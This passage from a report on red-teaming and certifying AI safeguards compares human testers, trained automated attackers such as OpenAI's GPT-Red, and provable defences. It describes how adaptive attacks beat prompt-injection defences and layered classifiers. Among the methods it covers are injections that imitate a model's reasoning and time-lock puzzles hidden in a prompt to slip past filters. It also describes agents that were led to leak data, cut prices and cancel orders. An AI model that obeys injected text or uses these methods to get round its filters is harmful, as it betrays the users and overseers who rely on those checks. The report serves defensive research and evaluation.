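The most telling result from Nasr and colleagues may be from a test with no added defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, while evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested only the fixed attack could therefore have given this model a useless filter and truthfully reported that no attack got through. GPT-5 Mini was also the hardest model to attack, and with the various defences added, search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect a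 larger budget to raise these figures but did not test this.

They conclude that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack is not robust, while one that survives testing may still not be. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day is not secure in the cryptographic sense. But researchers who write safety cases do care how hard a defence is to break, because a day's work on a cluster could be well beyond the novice they want to stop.

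Developers often respond to weak individual defences by combining several. McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built an open version of such a system, with one classifier checking the input to a small open model and another checking its output. They set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products and made attacks harder. Three standard automated attacks, none adjusted to the system, failed on every question in a set of clearly dangerous ones, even though the best attack had 40 tries at each.

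An attack designed for layered systems then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The attacker saw no scores, but could tell which layer had blocked an attempt. Preparing the attack took 507 hours on H100 AI processors. McKenzie and colleagues also prepared a version on a different system, which took only 15 processor-hours and succeeded on 33%. However, they had checked the target's separate components to choose which attempts to combine.

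McKenzie and colleagues attacked a system that was weaker than a commercial one in several ways. Its classifiers were small, and its output classifier read a reply only once it was complete. Anthropic's output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and they say the less demanding attack would not work against it. They do report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer stopped them. Commenting on Anthropic's bounty programme, they accept that human red-teaming may represent attackers of low to medium sophistication well, but warn that a time-limited exercise could "severely overestimate" a system's security.

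### Training a filter against human attackers

Developers can also use the attacks that people find to improve a safeguard. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried this on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). It built a filter for a language model that continued short stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was newly injured. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe that a real system must never cause.

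Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write passages describing injuries that the filter would accept, retrained the filter on the results, and repeated the process with stronger methods. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that suggested wording changes. The contractors could write any text, including sentences the story model would almost never produce. The researchers allowed this because they expected that powerful AI systems might one day deliberately try to get past their filters.

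The training made the contractors' work harder. The average time to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. Ziegler and colleagues found no improvement on ordinary story continuations. At strict settings that rejected about a quarter of harmless text, the original and final filters each missed two of 2,447 injuries. Two misses are too few to reveal a modest change in either direction.

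The team had hoped to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. The team later judged that it had fallen well short of this goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a story in which a character dies suddenly and violently. The filter estimated the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the text to pass.

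The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter recognising signs of its contractors' attacks. If so, the doubled times measured resistance only to those contractors and to people who attacked in the same way. But the team also blamed its own choices. It had used small models, seldom retrained the filter while collecting attacks, and given contractors a reason to write borderline cases instead of obvious injuries, so it did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work.

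### How weak the original tests were

Supporters of human red-teaming can accept all these results. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had been tested only against fixed lists of attacks or standard attack programs, and FAR.AI's system had scored 0% against attacks that took no account of its design. None of these defences had survived thousands of hours of work by well-paid experts. The results are direct evidence that weak tests mislead people, but only indirect evidence about what strong human tests miss.

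People succeeded in every challenge of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, including those the search program failed. A prize competition before publication would probably have exposed weaknesses in the defences it covered. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to continue human red-teaming and to tell participants about every defence in the system.

A direct test of the argument would need a defence that resisted a serious human effort and then failed against a stronger attacker. Anthropic's intermediate classifier system is a partial example. It survived a bounty programme before outside experts broke it, but those experts were also people, using automated tools. Redwood's filter is another partial example, though its human attackers were contractors rather than experts.

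The failure rates also come from defences the attackers selected. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the system settles its plan of action before reading untrusted text, because most of their test attacks could not have succeeded against such designs. We cannot infer from twelve selected defences how often a heavily tested commercial safeguard will fail. But the results show how wrong a developer's impression can be, since failure rates of 1% or 2% rose to 95% or more once the attackers adapted.

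### When long public attack does earn trust

Cryptographers argue that failed attacks can be evidence of security. People trust established ciphers because experts have attacked them for years, in some cases decades, without finding a practical way in. Schneier (1999) makes this argument in the same *Crypto-Gram* essay and compares it with medicine, where new drugs go through years of testing before doctors adopt them. He objects to treating a short contest as a substitute for years of expert attack.

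Attack can justify this kind of trust only if analysts know the full design. Schneier lists several ciphers that researchers broke within months of disclosure, although some had been in wide use for years. Any weakness should count, even one too slow to exploit, because it means the design is less secure than its makers claimed. Experts also need a reason to spend time on the system, such as its importance or the chance to publish what they find. Schneier considered his own contest fair on these grounds. It offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a published cipher he had helped design, and did not specify what a winning result had to be.

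AI safeguards meet some of these conditions. They protect widely used products, and capable researchers want to study them. Anthropic's later bounty programmes also recorded attacks that fell short of a universal jailbreak. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights of a commercial model or its classifiers, and the target rarely stays the same long enough for decades of analysis to accumulate, as they can for a cipher. For example, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier about three weeks after launch.

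Cryptographers can also estimate how well a cipher will resist stronger attackers, which developers of AI safeguards usually cannot do for their own systems. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 2^56 possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion. If there is no shortcut, a designer can calculate how much faster computers must become before trying them all is practical. According to an article collected in Schneier's *Essays* (1998), 56 bits were enough in the mid-1970s but could be far too few by the late 1990s. Forecasts could still be wrong. In 1977 the writer Martin Gardner declared that nobody would ever factor a 129-digit number, but someone factored it in 1994. Refusal training and classifiers have no equivalent of key length, so their developers cannot make the same calculation even after years of failed attacks.

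## The case for testing against trained automated attackers

Developers who can't calculate how well a safeguard will resist a stronger attacker can build such an attacker and measure the result. OpenAI and others propose that developers train a model to break their safeguards, run it against each new version before release, and train the next version on the attacks it finds. They would also keep human testers, but they say human exercises take a long time to organise and produce too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model on.

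When a developer changes a safeguard after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, it can run the same automated attacker on the new version without recruiting anyone, as a bounty programme would have to. If the attacker has already broken older models, those successes serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends. The developer can also give the attacker more compute and better feedback than most criminals could get.

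### Early automated red-teaming

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier score the answers for offensiveness. The chatbot was based on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. When they only prompted the attacking model for questions, 3.7% of the half million it wrote drew an offensive reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing such replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced a successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

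Another version of the attacker was trained with a stronger penalty for departing from its original way of writing. Its questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human testers, but the people and the programs tended to find different failures. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained attackers. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended their method as a complement to manual testing.

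In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make automated attacks more varied. They first used a language model to generate many goals, each with its own test of success, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. They then trained an attacker model to achieve these goals over a series of attempts, rewarding it for succeeding and for using a different style from its earlier attempts. Having a separate test for each goal also let them automate indirect prompt injection, where the attacker might want almost anything and a single classifier for offensive text can't detect whether the attack worked.

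By December 2025 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, as it described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues built it from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. They describe it as the largest safety training run anyone has documented. Each round of training works roughly like this:

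1. The system picks an ordinary task, such as researching a topic on the web, and a defender model to do it. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside server.
2. The attacker drafts some text to go in one place the defender will read, often a single search result or email. It can try drafts on the defender, see what the defender does, and revise them.
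3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, in which case the attacker earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
5. Training adjusts both models according to their rewards.

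The defender has to finish its task so that it can't earn rewards by refusing everything. Letting the attacker revise its drafts also makes a large difference. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it could learn from each attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage was largest with many attempts.

The checks are necessary because a trained attacker will exploit any mistake in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. Bounty hunters also exploited Anthropic's grading rubric, but an automated attacker can repeat such a trick thousands of times during training and learn little else. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues also reject conversations that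 no real user would plausibly have, and requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation. They report that the checks work very well, though they base this on reading examples.

Their early attackers had the same problem as the one that kept asking about invisibility. An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow group of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were very good at resisting particular kinds of attack, so that no single method would work on all of them. In one experiment they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

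Letting the defenders improve during training also helped. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the models it practised on but did worse against others. In self-play, where both sides trained, later versions of the attacker beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier versions did. The defenders also gained more robustness, and gained it faster, than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

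### GPT-Red compared with people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 competition in indirect prompt injection. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against the same target, GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. They report in OpenAI's summary that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

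Part of this gap comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, without any training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit one attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could try out drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues did not give the people and the programs equal budgets, so we can't tell from the figures which would win with the same time or money. They also caution that people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. A competition with fixed scenarios gives people little chance to show this.

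GPT-Red also worked outside these scenarios. An AI agent made by Andon Labs, which tests agents on real tasks, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten tasks where the goal was to steal data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

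OpenAI's main example of a new discovery by GPT-Red is an attack that imitates the notes a model makes while reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's claims as its own conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an unconnected team of people used a very similar attack in a winning entry to a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack before the team first wrote about it. Whoever was first, the example suggests that GPT-Red's advantage comes more from persistence than from having ideas that people can't have. One of its creators told MIT Technology Review that, compared with a human tester, it is very good at finding exactly which version of an attack works best.

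### GPT-5.6 against human and automated attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6's predecessors, starting with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI has named each as the first). The table shows GPT-5.6's results on several of the tests that Wallace and colleagues report.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
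| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | Resisted all; the one apparent success was a grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and a whole domain left out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

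If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 only on the recorded human attacks, it could have reported a perfect score despite serious weaknesses. GPT-Red still found attacks that worked in the same scenarios, and on the hardest tests GPT-5.6 failed between about a tenth and nearly half of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether surviving human attacks shows robustness to stronger attackers, but the comparison has several problems.

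The most important caveat is that nobody adapted the human attacks to GPT-5.6. People wrote them for a competition against other models, and Wallace and colleagues replayed them. This is the kind of static test that Nasr and colleagues showed could make a weak defence look strong. The people who wrote the attacks might well have beaten GPT-5.6 if they could have tried new ones on it. The result therefore shows that old human attacks no longer work on this model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether human red-teaming would have missed what GPT-Red found.

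The hardest tests, by contrast, use attacks that are much more dangerous than average, so they make the model look weaker than it would against typical attacks. To build one such test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of some of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

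Some of the remaining failures may also be grading errors. Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous cases and mistakes in the labels or rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible. They had people check the only apparent success among the human attacks, which turned out to be a grading error, but checking many failures is harder. They also ran GPT-Red's attacks without the additional protections a real product has, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

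The test also favours GPT-5.6 because the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas GPT-Red had finished training before it could learn from GPT-5.6. During self-play, the attacker's success rate would fall when a defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues measured a success rate below 4% before GPT-Red had trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise its drafts, but more training might have taught it a new strategy. The natural next test would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and see how far its success rate recovers.

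GPT-Red's success rates of 84% on GPT-5.1 and under 4% on GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of scenarios in which it succeeded and the second is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios. The real share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the scenarios where the model is weakest, but it could still be well above 4%.

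Averages also depend on which attacks they include. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on about 4% of a set that imitated the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 had failed on about 95% of that set. Indirect attacks, which come through tools and outside content, also succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates as 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two others in the same family.

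OpenAI designed the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests. It won't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its newest model is robust, although it published its worst results alongside its best.

### Can the attacker miss what the defender misses?

GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from the same family of models and probably share much of their training. If models in this family rarely generate a certain kind of attack, GPT-Red may never try it and GPT-5.6 may never learn to resist it. GPT-5.6 would then do well on the test despite being vulnerable, because the test would not include that attack.

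Supporters can reply that reinforcement learning doesn't depend entirely on what a model would think of at the start. GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and learned more complex attacks because they earned a reward. Being related to the target can also help an attacker, because a model that reasons in a similar way is well placed to imitate the target's reasoning, as GPT-Red's best-known attack does. These are good reasons to expect GPT-Red to find many weaknesses, but only a test with people or unrelated models as attackers could show whether it finds the ones they would.

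An attacker can also miss weaknesses because it has come to rely too heavily on one method. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Active Attacks*, using small open models: an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and targets with up to about 7 billion. They periodically trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so those attacks no longer earned a reward. They also reset the attacker to its original state to stop it from returning to its earlier methods. The attacker found the easy weaknesses first, and once those were gone it had to look for harder ones.

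Yun and colleagues then compared this attacker with a leading earlier one that had trained against a fixed target. They trained one model to resist each attacker, then tested each model against the other attacker. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the old attacker's prompts, while the old attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on the new attacker's prompts. The new method needed only 6% more computation.

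OpenAI and Yun and colleagues both change the defenders as the attacker improves, but GPT-Red faces many defenders and keeps what it has learned, while the attacker in *Active Attacks* starts again after each round. *Active Attacks* used much weaker models and measured only whether they gave harmful replies, so its results are weak evidence about GPT-5.6. Its code is public, which lets other researchers check the results.

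### Does training on an attacker teach the wrong lesson?

The swap also illustrates overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the attacks it trained on without becoming much more robust to others. A developer who trained a model against the old attacker and then tested it with a similar one would not have seen the 31% failure rate. Redwood Research's team suspected that its injury filter had overfit in the same way.

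GPT-5.6's robustness to prompt injection partly carried over beyond the data it was trained on. Wallace and colleagues left agentic coding and one dataset from each of the other domains out of its prompt-injection training, and its resistance on them still rose. They also tested whether it had become cautious about everything and found no loss of ordinary ability. But it did much worse on some of the held-out tests than against GPT-Red's average direct attack. Some of those tests used unusually strong attacks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from overfitting.

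The narrow range of GPT-Red's training is a more definite limit. It trained mainly on prompt injection and had less practice with images, attacks that span several messages, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review notes that human attackers would have little trouble with the back-and-forth conversations that GPT-Red handles badly. So GPT-Red's results are weak evidence about the weapons-related jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty programmes test for.

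OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it spent the equivalent of over 700,000 A100 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI also says in the card that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch. The Institute's experts had already found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

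OpenAI may have fixed many other weaknesses as a result of its search, and these reports don't show whether it was looking for the same attacks as the Institute. But people evidently still found weaknesses after a very large automated search. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a supplement to human testers. For example, it uses GPT-Red to look for all the variations of an attack that a person has invented.

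The last objection is that a model that passes GPT-Red's test has survived only one attacker and may fail against a better-trained successor. Supporters of automated testing can accept this. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and expect to keep training stronger attackers as their defenders improve. Their method has the advantage of measuring how well a particular attacker does against a particular model, and a developer can repeat the measurement whenever either changes. The results help estimate the failure probability in a certificate, but only for a class of attackers that contains GPT-Red.

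### A combined protocol

A better test would use people and automated attackers together. Nobody has yet published results from a full test of this kind on a leading model, but most of its parts already exist.

Human and automated attackers would work on the same frozen version of the system, with the same goals and definition of success. They would first work separately, so that the results show what each can find alone. People could then give their best ideas to the automated attackers and develop the automated attackers' promising attempts. Graders would check apparent successes by hand, or a random sample if there were too many. The developer would also report how often the system refused ordinary requests. As the positive control, the same attackers would be run on an older model with known weaknesses.

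The testers would set budgets before starting. The budget for human attackers would cover the number of participants, their experience, their hours and what they can earn. The budget for automated attackers would cover queries, compute and money, including the cost of training the attacker. The testers would also state what each attacker can see and whether it can practise on a copy of the target. Fixing these terms in advance stops a developer from ending the test as soon as the results look good, or extending only the parts that are going well.

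At least one attacker should have played no part in training the defence. Ideally, an outside organisation would build it from a different family of models, which would make shared blind spots less likely. It should be free to train against the finished system, since otherwise the defence is the last to adapt, as it was with GPT-5.6. Once the developer trains a new model on that attacker's successful attacks, the attacker is no longer independent, and the next test needs a different one.

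The results should show how attackers' success changes with effort, because a single rate can hide large differences between systems. Suppose attackers reach 2% of their goals on each of two systems after ten attempts per goal. After a thousand attempts, they have reached 3% on the first system and 60% on the second. A report that stopped at ten attempts would rate the systems equally. Wallace and colleagues already plot some results this way, showing GPT-Red's successes against the number of queries or the amount of text it generates. The curve that Clymer and colleagues propose for human testers would serve the same purpose.

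Testers could compare human and automated attackers on one chart by plotting success rate against the money spent on wages and compute. They would still need to report the number of people and the number of queries, because neither total spending nor total hours shows these. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably have found more failures.

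## The case for guarantees that do not depend on a particular attacker

A red-teaming test covers only the attackers who took part, however large its budget. A developer who wants to rule out successful attacks by attackers nobody has built yet needs another kind of evidence. Some researchers try to prove a bound that covers every attack of a certain kind. Others design the system so that an attacker never gets the opportunity to attack.

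*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses proofs because stronger attacks kept breaking defences for image classifiers. A proof holds however skilled the attacker is, provided the attack stays within the stated limits.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into one that provably resists small changes to an image. It works like this:

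1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the label that comes up most often, or no answer if no label is clearly ahead.

The noise is much larger than the changes the attacker may make, so the noisy copies of an altered photo look much like the noisy copies of the original. If the classifier labels 90% of the original's copies "panda", a tiny alteration cannot change the majority. To find out how large an alteration could, Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would be easiest to fool among all those that give the measured percentages. Even for that classifier, the label stays the same for any change smaller than

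R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The leading label's probability on a noisy copy is at least p_A, and every other label's is at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

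Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixels by 16 brightness levels out of 255 without changing the label. If p_A were 0.99 and p_B were 0.01, R would rise to about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They set the procedure to have at most a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius. The resulting certificate specifies the classifier, the failure probability, the attackers covered, and their budget. It covers every attacker, including one who has the weights and unlimited computing power. The budget limits how much the image may change, rather than the attacker's time or number of queries.

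The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with at least the given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

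Certifying one image took 110 seconds. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker working within the radius may also be able to make the system decline to answer, though not give a different label.

Because text has no pixels to blur, *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words at random and replaces them with similar ones, which allows a certificate against changes to a few words. Other methods for text make assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM, for example, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, because some machine-written jailbreaks stop working after a few edits. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once more than a given number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) more realistically allows a small fraction of the altered attacks to succeed, but it estimates that fraction from experiments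 and fits a curve to measured attack success rates. Its guarantee therefore depends on the attacks used for the measurement, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose might survive many more edits.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) developed a simpler certificate for language models. It addresses a known type of jailbreak, in which the attacker adds a string of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request. The procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit *d*. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

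The proof takes only a few lines. If the attacker has added no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter would flag that request on its own, the system must reject the attack as well. For a request P and any added string α of at most *d* tokens,

Pr(system rejects P + α) ≥ Pr(filter flags P)

A developer can calculate the certified detection rate without running any attacks, by testing the filter on ordinary harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 requests. The certificate covers every possible string of 20 tokens, of which there are more than 10^89 with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

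The guarantee requires extra computation and causes more false alarms. If the attacker adds all the tokens at the end, a limit of six requires only seven checks. If the attacker can scatter them through the prompt, the system has to check a version with every possible set of up to six tokens removed. That means 60,460 versions for a 20-token prompt and nearly 1.3 billion for a 100-token prompt. In tests on short harmless prompts, the average time with DistilBERT rose from 0.32 seconds at a limit of two scattered tokens to 28 seconds at six. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the system still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

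The guarantee holds only if the forbidden request is still there once the added tokens are erased. If a user asks the kitchen assistant that must not discuss desserts for a brownie recipe and adds 15 nonsense tokens, erase-and-check will uncover the plain request. But if the user asks how a bakery makes its dense, square chocolate cakes, erasing tokens will never produce the words "brownie recipe". The filter has to recognise the rephrased request, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. People in Anthropic's first bounty programme reworded their questions heavily, so a guarantee against a limited number of added tokens would have covered few of their attacks. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

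### Certificates from 2026

Researchers have since made certificates for language models more efficient and extended them to conversations. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into a fixed structure, which they assume the attacker cannot change, and a part the attacker can change. They randomly delete tokens from the second part and train the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. These attack success rates are experimental measurements, while the certificate covers only changes to a limited number of tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes another smoothing defence, which needs only query access and so can also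 protect closed models.

Conversations are harder to certify because the attacker gets a new chance with every message. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest bound: if a model stays safe with probability at least *p* on each turn, whatever the attacker does, then it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*^k. With 95% per turn, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. A developer who needs a 90% guarantee for the conversation could allow only two turns.

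They improve on this by grouping similar states of a conversation into clusters. A model may be very likely to stay safe while the conversation remains in one cluster, and less likely to when it moves to another. In their example, a per-turn bound of 90% guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe over 20 turns. If the model is 98% safe on turns within a cluster and 70% safe on each of three moves between clusters, the bound rises to 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 24%. They also prove that without some such structure, no method can guarantee better than *p*^k for every system.

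Even the better figure is too low for a dangerous subject, and it covers only minor attacks. In the experiments, the certificate allowed the attacker to change up to five characters of a reference message. Liu and colleagues also tested six models against attacks that lead a conversation step by step towards a forbidden subject. They found that the models stayed safe more often than the certified bound guarantees, but they state that the formal guarantee does not cover such attacks. They also estimate some of the bound's parameters by sampling, which could miss the worst case. Certificates for conversations exist in 2026, but none of these covers the free rephrasing that human red-teamers use.

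### Removing the opportunity

Prompt injection allows a different approach, because the attacker is not the person giving the instructions. A developer may be able to keep an AI agent from treating the attacker's text as instructions at all. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of AI agents, describes two ways to do this, which developers can combine.

In Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, one model plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text and can only return values, such as a price or a date. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to find the cheapest of three hotels. The first model plans to open three pages, get a price from each and report the lowest. One page contains a hidden instruction to email the traveller's passport number to a stranger. The second model may follow this instruction, but it has no email tool, and the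 plan has no step for sending email.

The hotel can still lie about its price. The second protection, information-flow control, limits the damage by labelling each piece of data with its source and checking the label before a sensitive action. A rule could forbid the assistant to pay an account or send private data to an address if the account number or address came from a web page. If the program enforces the rules correctly, they hold however clever the injected text is.

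This guarantee assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, that the developer has labelled the data and written the rules correctly, and that the program tracks every path data can take. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that tracking is rarely complete, and gives examples from CaMeL, a system that uses the dual-LLM pattern. Most information-flow systems also tolerate small leaks, such as the one bit about secret data that an observer may learn from whether the program finishes. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, another such system, has a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

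The design also limits what an assistant can do. If a user says "do whatever my landlord asks in this email", the planning model cannot make a full plan, because the steps are in text it must not read. A developer can let it read the email or relax the rules, but each exception gives attackers something to exploit. Information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, so a claim that a product is "secure by design" means little without a list of the exceptions.

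### Attackers with limited computing power

The guarantees from smoothing and erase-and-check hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually accept a weaker guarantee, that breaking a code would take longer than the age of the universe. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could similarly be safe from every realistic attacker while remaining vulnerable to one with unlimited computing power.

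Garg and colleagues constructed a classifier that resists attackers with limited computing power but not those with unlimited computing power. They took a classifier that small changes can fool and attached a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new signature, and forging one would take an infeasible amount of computation. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can try every possible signature until one works, and then fool the classifier as before. An attacker could also try to substitute a different checking key, so Garg and colleagues encode the key so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

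The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the attacker can make only a limited number of changes. It shows that safety from realistic attackers can differ greatly from safety from all attackers. But the example works because someone signs each genuine input before the attacker touches it. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon writes the request, so there is no earlier, genuine version to sign. Garg and colleagues say their result establishes only that such a problem exists, and they leave open whether the same is true of practical tasks such as recognising images.

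Computational limits can also work against the defender. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use much less computation than the model they guard. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. Extra processors don't help, because the calculation has to run step by step.

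The attacker locks a forbidden request in a time-lock puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. If time-lock puzzles are secure, then for some models no sufficiently fast prompt filter can block the harmful prompts while letting ordinary ones through.

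Ball and colleagues prove that filtering a model's answers for harm can also fail, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Their proof concerns harm that no efficient program can recognise from the text, just as the harm in a complicated business plan may appear only after someone carries it out. They accept that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. A recipe for a known poison may be such a case.

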